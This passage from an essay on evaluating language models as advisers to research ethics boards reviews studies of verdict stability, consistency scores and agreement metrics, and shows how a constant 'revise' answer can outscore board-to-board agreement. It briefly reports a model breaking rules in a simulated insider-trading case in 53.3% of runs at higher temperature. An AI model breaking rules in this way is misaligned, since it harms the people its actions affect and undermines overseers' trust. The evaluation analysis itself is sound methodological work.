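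The format of the question mattered too. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions, so that the model just responded to the post, changed 55%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format has a larger effect than content, but the comparison is uneven because they tested format on a smaller sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. "Other at fault", the most stable verdict, made up a quarter of that sample but 55.6% of the verdicts on the full set, so the sample overrepresented cases whose verdicts change easily. The 55% figure also depends on a model that sorted free-form advice into the five verdicts. When two people sorted 100 responses, they agreed on only 66.1%.

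A tester comparing models with boards should still fix the format in advance and report it. Asking for reasons before the verdict matches boards more closely, because boards discuss an application before deciding. The tester could also use repeated runs to find fragile cases easily. The more a model's verdict on a post varied over repeated runs, the more likely it was to change when the post was rewritten, although the correlation was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

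### Four conditions that need almost no moral labels

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans turned the idea of consistency into a fuller test in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They set four conditions, illustrated here with the invented study of pupils' moods:

- Verdict stability: rewording the application does not change the verdict.
- Monotonicity: as one morally relevant quantity rises, such as the hours before an adult reads a pupil's answers, the share of rejections moves in only one direction or stays level.
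- Decisiveness: repeated runs of the same application do not split evenly between verdicts.
- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and every relevant authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

Each condition has a score with a maximum of 1. For decisiveness, if p is the share of runs in which the model takes a given action, the score is:

D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p) over the levels of stakes

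The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a model that scores zero on any condition scores zero overall. A negative score for Pareto viability counts as zero.

The researchers tested nine models as workplace agents in three scenarios. In the first, the agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. In the second, it could recommend a costlier smart-home plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it could answer a bank customer's question about data or just link to the privacy policy. Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model ran every combination 100 times. Further versions added facts that made one option clearly right. In all, each model made 10,500 decisions.

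At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a given action by 99 percentage points. That was the most extreme result among 135 combinations of model, scenario and stakes, but eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one combination. Mistral Large was the steadiest, with a largest gap of 46 points. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6.

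A good score in one scenario did little to predict a model's score in the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the bank customer. The models did best on monotonicity, where only five of 27 scores fell below 0.9. Most of them therefore responded to rising stakes in an orderly way, even when their verdicts also depended on wording. The results show that testing a model with a single wording can give a badly misleading picture of how it behaves. Three scenarios are too few to rank the models, and the researchers do not try to.

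*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) provides weaker evidence. The researchers wrote 36 prompts, three for each combination of four scenarios and three schools of ethics (duty-based, utilitarian and virtue ethics). They gave the prompts to three small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to the same set of three prompts.

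The study reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate comes from seven contradictions in nine pairs of answers, all about whether to lie to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. The study's tables imply contradictions in 19 of all 108 pairs, or 18%.

Some of the prompts also concern opposite acts. In one, the model must judge whether the lie, described as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, is morally correct. In another, it must judge whether telling the truth, described as putting a rule ahead of a vulnerable person, is morally correct. In the worked example, Llama calls the matter complex and leans towards compassion in both answers. The researchers count the answers as contradictory because the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one and on weighing honesty against harm in the other, although many readers would consider them compatible.

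### Consistent and wrong

Consistency is a poor guide to moral quality if a program can achieve it without judging anything. Under Libert and colleagues' scoring, a program that always picks the same option gets full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. It gets zero for Pareto viability, and therefore zero overall, because half of the clear-cut versions favour each option and the program is right only half the time. But Pareto viability is the only condition that requires moral labels, and a program that ignores the case can score as well as a principled model on the other three.

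Opposite policies can also score about equally well. In the bank customer case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the information at every level of stakes and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 followed the bank's instruction to hold back in 85–90% of runs and scored 0.80. The researchers intended this because they wanted a test that people with different values could accept. A tester therefore needs other evidence to decide which model to use.

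No model can do well on both decisiveness and the proposed test of matching the distribution of boards' verdicts. A model that exactly reproduced a 60/40 split would score only 0.04 for decisiveness (1 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4).

It is also easy to make a model look more consistent across repeated runs. If a model answers "revise" in 80% of runs and "reject" in the rest, two runs agree 68% of the time. If each verdict is instead the majority of five runs, two verdicts agree 89% of the time, although the model's judgment has not changed. Developers can also lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Libert and colleagues tested this setting in a simulated insider-trading case, where DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of zero and 53.3% at 0.6.

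De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on whether more consistency brings better judgment. They trained Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it preferred. They then tested the model on material from outside the novels.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
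|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training more than halved the verdict changes, but none of the other measures improved appreciably and two got worse. The rise in accepted framing is small, and the model being tested did the scoring. When a larger Google model rescored the same answers, the rise was 4.3 points. The study tested only one small model, with one training run per configuration, though two variants of the training produced the same general pattern.

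Giving the original model four worked examples cut the verdict changes further, to 2.1%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. The examples also reduced how often it sided with the narrator, to 26.8%, so greater consistency does not always make a model more pliable. The consistency score alone would not reveal either change. This matters for ethics review because an application is the researchers' own account of their study, and a reviewer that accepts their framing may consistently approve a risky study.

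If every board follows one model, the model's view also spreads to all of them, whether it is right or wrong. Chandak and colleagues found that models already tend to repeat one answer on clinical dilemmas that divide physicians. If each of 67 boards independently had a 20% chance of accepting a bad consent procedure, about 13 would accept it and the rest would object, which might alert somebody to the problem. If all 67 followed one model with the same 20% chance of error, there would be a 20% chance that every board accepted the procedure and none objected.

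Libert and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise their score could encourage rigid rule-following, and recommend using the score as a check instead of a reward. This seems right. A model is unfit to advise a board if its verdict depends on phrasing, but consistent verdicts are not enough to show that it judges well.

### Beating the boards with one word

A company could truthfully claim that its model agrees with ethics boards more often than the boards agree with one another, even if the model always answered "revise". On the herbal medicine trial, such a model would agree with a random board 60% of the time, while two random boards would agree with each other 49% of the time.

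This follows from simple arithmetic. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of boards giving each verdict, and let M be the largest share. Two boards drawn from a large pool agree with probability:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² ≤ p₁M + p₂M + p₃M = M

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. A random board therefore gives the most common verdict at least as often as two random boards agree with each other. In a small group, two different boards agree slightly less often than the formula gives (49% instead of 52% here), which widens the gap. In a large pool, the two rates are equal only if the boards are unanimous or split evenly among the verdicts they give.

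| Exercise | Two random boards agree | One constant answer agrees with a random board |
|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 49% | 60% |
| Infant sleep boxes | 61% | 75% |
| WHEAT, first response (Trace and Kolstoe's count) | 68% | 83% |
| WHEAT, final verdict | 59% | 75% |
| Australian data request, broad consent | 20% | 33% |
| Australian data request, no broad consent | 70% | 83% |
| Angell and colleagues' 18 applications | 72% | 78% |

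The program's constant answer is "approve" for WHEAT's final verdict and "revise" elsewhere, although any of the three verdicts would do equally well on the broad-consent request. In every row, the program agrees with boards more often than they agree with each other, because it never departs from the majority and some boards do. With two verdicts and a large pool, its advantage is greatest when boards split 75/25. It then agrees with 75% of boards, while two boards agree with each other 62.5% of the time.

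A company that wants to make a meaningful claim should at least show that its model scores higher than any single verdict repeated for every case. That requires a varied set of cases, because no model can beat the most common verdict on a single case.

### Leaving one board out

A more careful method compares the model with each board in turn. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed it to decide whether a model can replace a human labeler. Applied to ethics boards, it works like this:

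1. Set one board aside.
2. On each case, find the share of the remaining boards that the model matches and the share that the excluded board matches.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the excluded board, and how often the reverse is true.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher, after a small allowance for its lower cost.
5. Repeat for every board. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

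This is fairer than comparing two overall averages because the model and the excluded board are scored against the same boards on the same cases. But on the herbal medicine trial, the program that always answers "revise" still never scores lower than the excluded board. If the tester excludes one of the nine boards that asked for revisions, the two tie. If the tester excludes one of the six that rejected the trial, the program matches nine of the other 14 boards and the excluded board matches five.

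Angell and colleagues' 18 applications allow a version with more cases. This table gives the average agreement over all 18, without the statistical test.

| Board set aside | Its agreement with the other two | Agreement of "always revise" with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | 75% | 72% |
| Board 2 | 75% | 78% |
| Board 3 | 67% | 83% |

The program scores higher than two of the three boards. Eighteen applications are too few for the real test, which needs 50 to 100, but adding more of the same kind would not fix the problem. The test measures closeness to the other boards, so when one verdict is very common, a program can score well by always giving it.

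*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that corrects for chance. The tester draws at least three human verdicts on each case, replaces one with the model's and recalculates how much the panel agrees beyond chance. After many random repetitions, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a set margin, 10% by default. The test would suit boards because the same humans do not need to judge every case. With their best prompts, models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings.

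Correcting for chance agreement reveals the weakness of the constant program, which often agrees with boards but gives the panel no information about which applications are worse than others. If it replaced one of Angell and colleagues' three boards, average raw agreement would rise from 76% to 78% (counting the one approval with the requests for revisions), but kappa, the chance-corrected figure, would fall from 0.29 to about 0.10. Disagreement on the kappa scale would rise by roughly a quarter, well beyond the margin.

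Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale. Below that, people may agree too little to have a common view that the model could preserve. The English boards' agreement of 0.29 is above that threshold, but it is based on too few applications to show whether the test suits ethics boards. A model can also pass the test while ignoring a minority, such as boards that object to opt-out consent. When that matters, the researchers suggest running the test separately within each group.

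### How many boards a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express a model's performance as a number of people. This measure is known as survey equivalence or rater equivalence. To apply it to boards, a tester would check how well one board's verdict predicts the verdict of a further board, then repeat the check with the combined verdicts of a panel of two boards, then three and so on. Plotting these scores against panel size gives a "power curve". If a panel of four boards is the smallest that predicts as well as the model, the model is worth four boards.

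The result depends heavily on how the tester combines the verdicts. Suppose boards split 60/40 between "revise" and "reject" on every case. A single board then matches another board 52% of the time, the majority of five boards matches it 54% of the time, and the majority of 15 matches it 56% of the time. A program that always answers "revise" matches that board 60% of the time, more often than any finite panel that decides by majority, so the program would count as equivalent to infinitely many boards.

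Resnick and colleagues warn that a poor way of combining verdicts makes a model look better than it is. Their method also uses the other cases to estimate how common each verdict is. In this example, it would favour "revise" before counting any board's verdict, and the same program would be worth zero boards. Anyone who reports that a model is worth ten boards should therefore say how the panel reached its verdicts.

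They also argue that testers should usually score a model against one person at a time and average the results, instead of using the majority's answer as the label. Their proof uses a program that always gives the answer 60% of people favour. It agrees with 60% of individuals, but its score against the majority of a panel approaches 100% as the panel grows. Scoring against single boards removes this inflation, although it still rewards giving the most popular verdict.

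Resnick and colleagues' argument does not apply if each case has an objectively right answer and a mistake does the same harm whether the case was obvious or borderline. If those answers are also unknown, they find no justified way to score a model against human labels. A larger panel may rank two models in the wrong order even when a single person would rank them correctly.

They consider this combination uncommon, but ethics review may be an example. A dangerous study harms its participants just as much whether 60% or 95% of boards would have spotted the danger. Someone who also believes the study would be wrong whatever boards thought has little reason to trust any of these agreement scores as a measure of moral judgment.

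A calculation adapted from their article shows why. Suppose boards give the wrong verdict on ten of 100 applications. One model is right about all 100, so it agrees with the boards on 90. Another copies the boards' ten mistakes and makes ten of its own on other applications, so it also agrees with them on 90. Both models get the same score, although the first made no mistakes and the second made 20.
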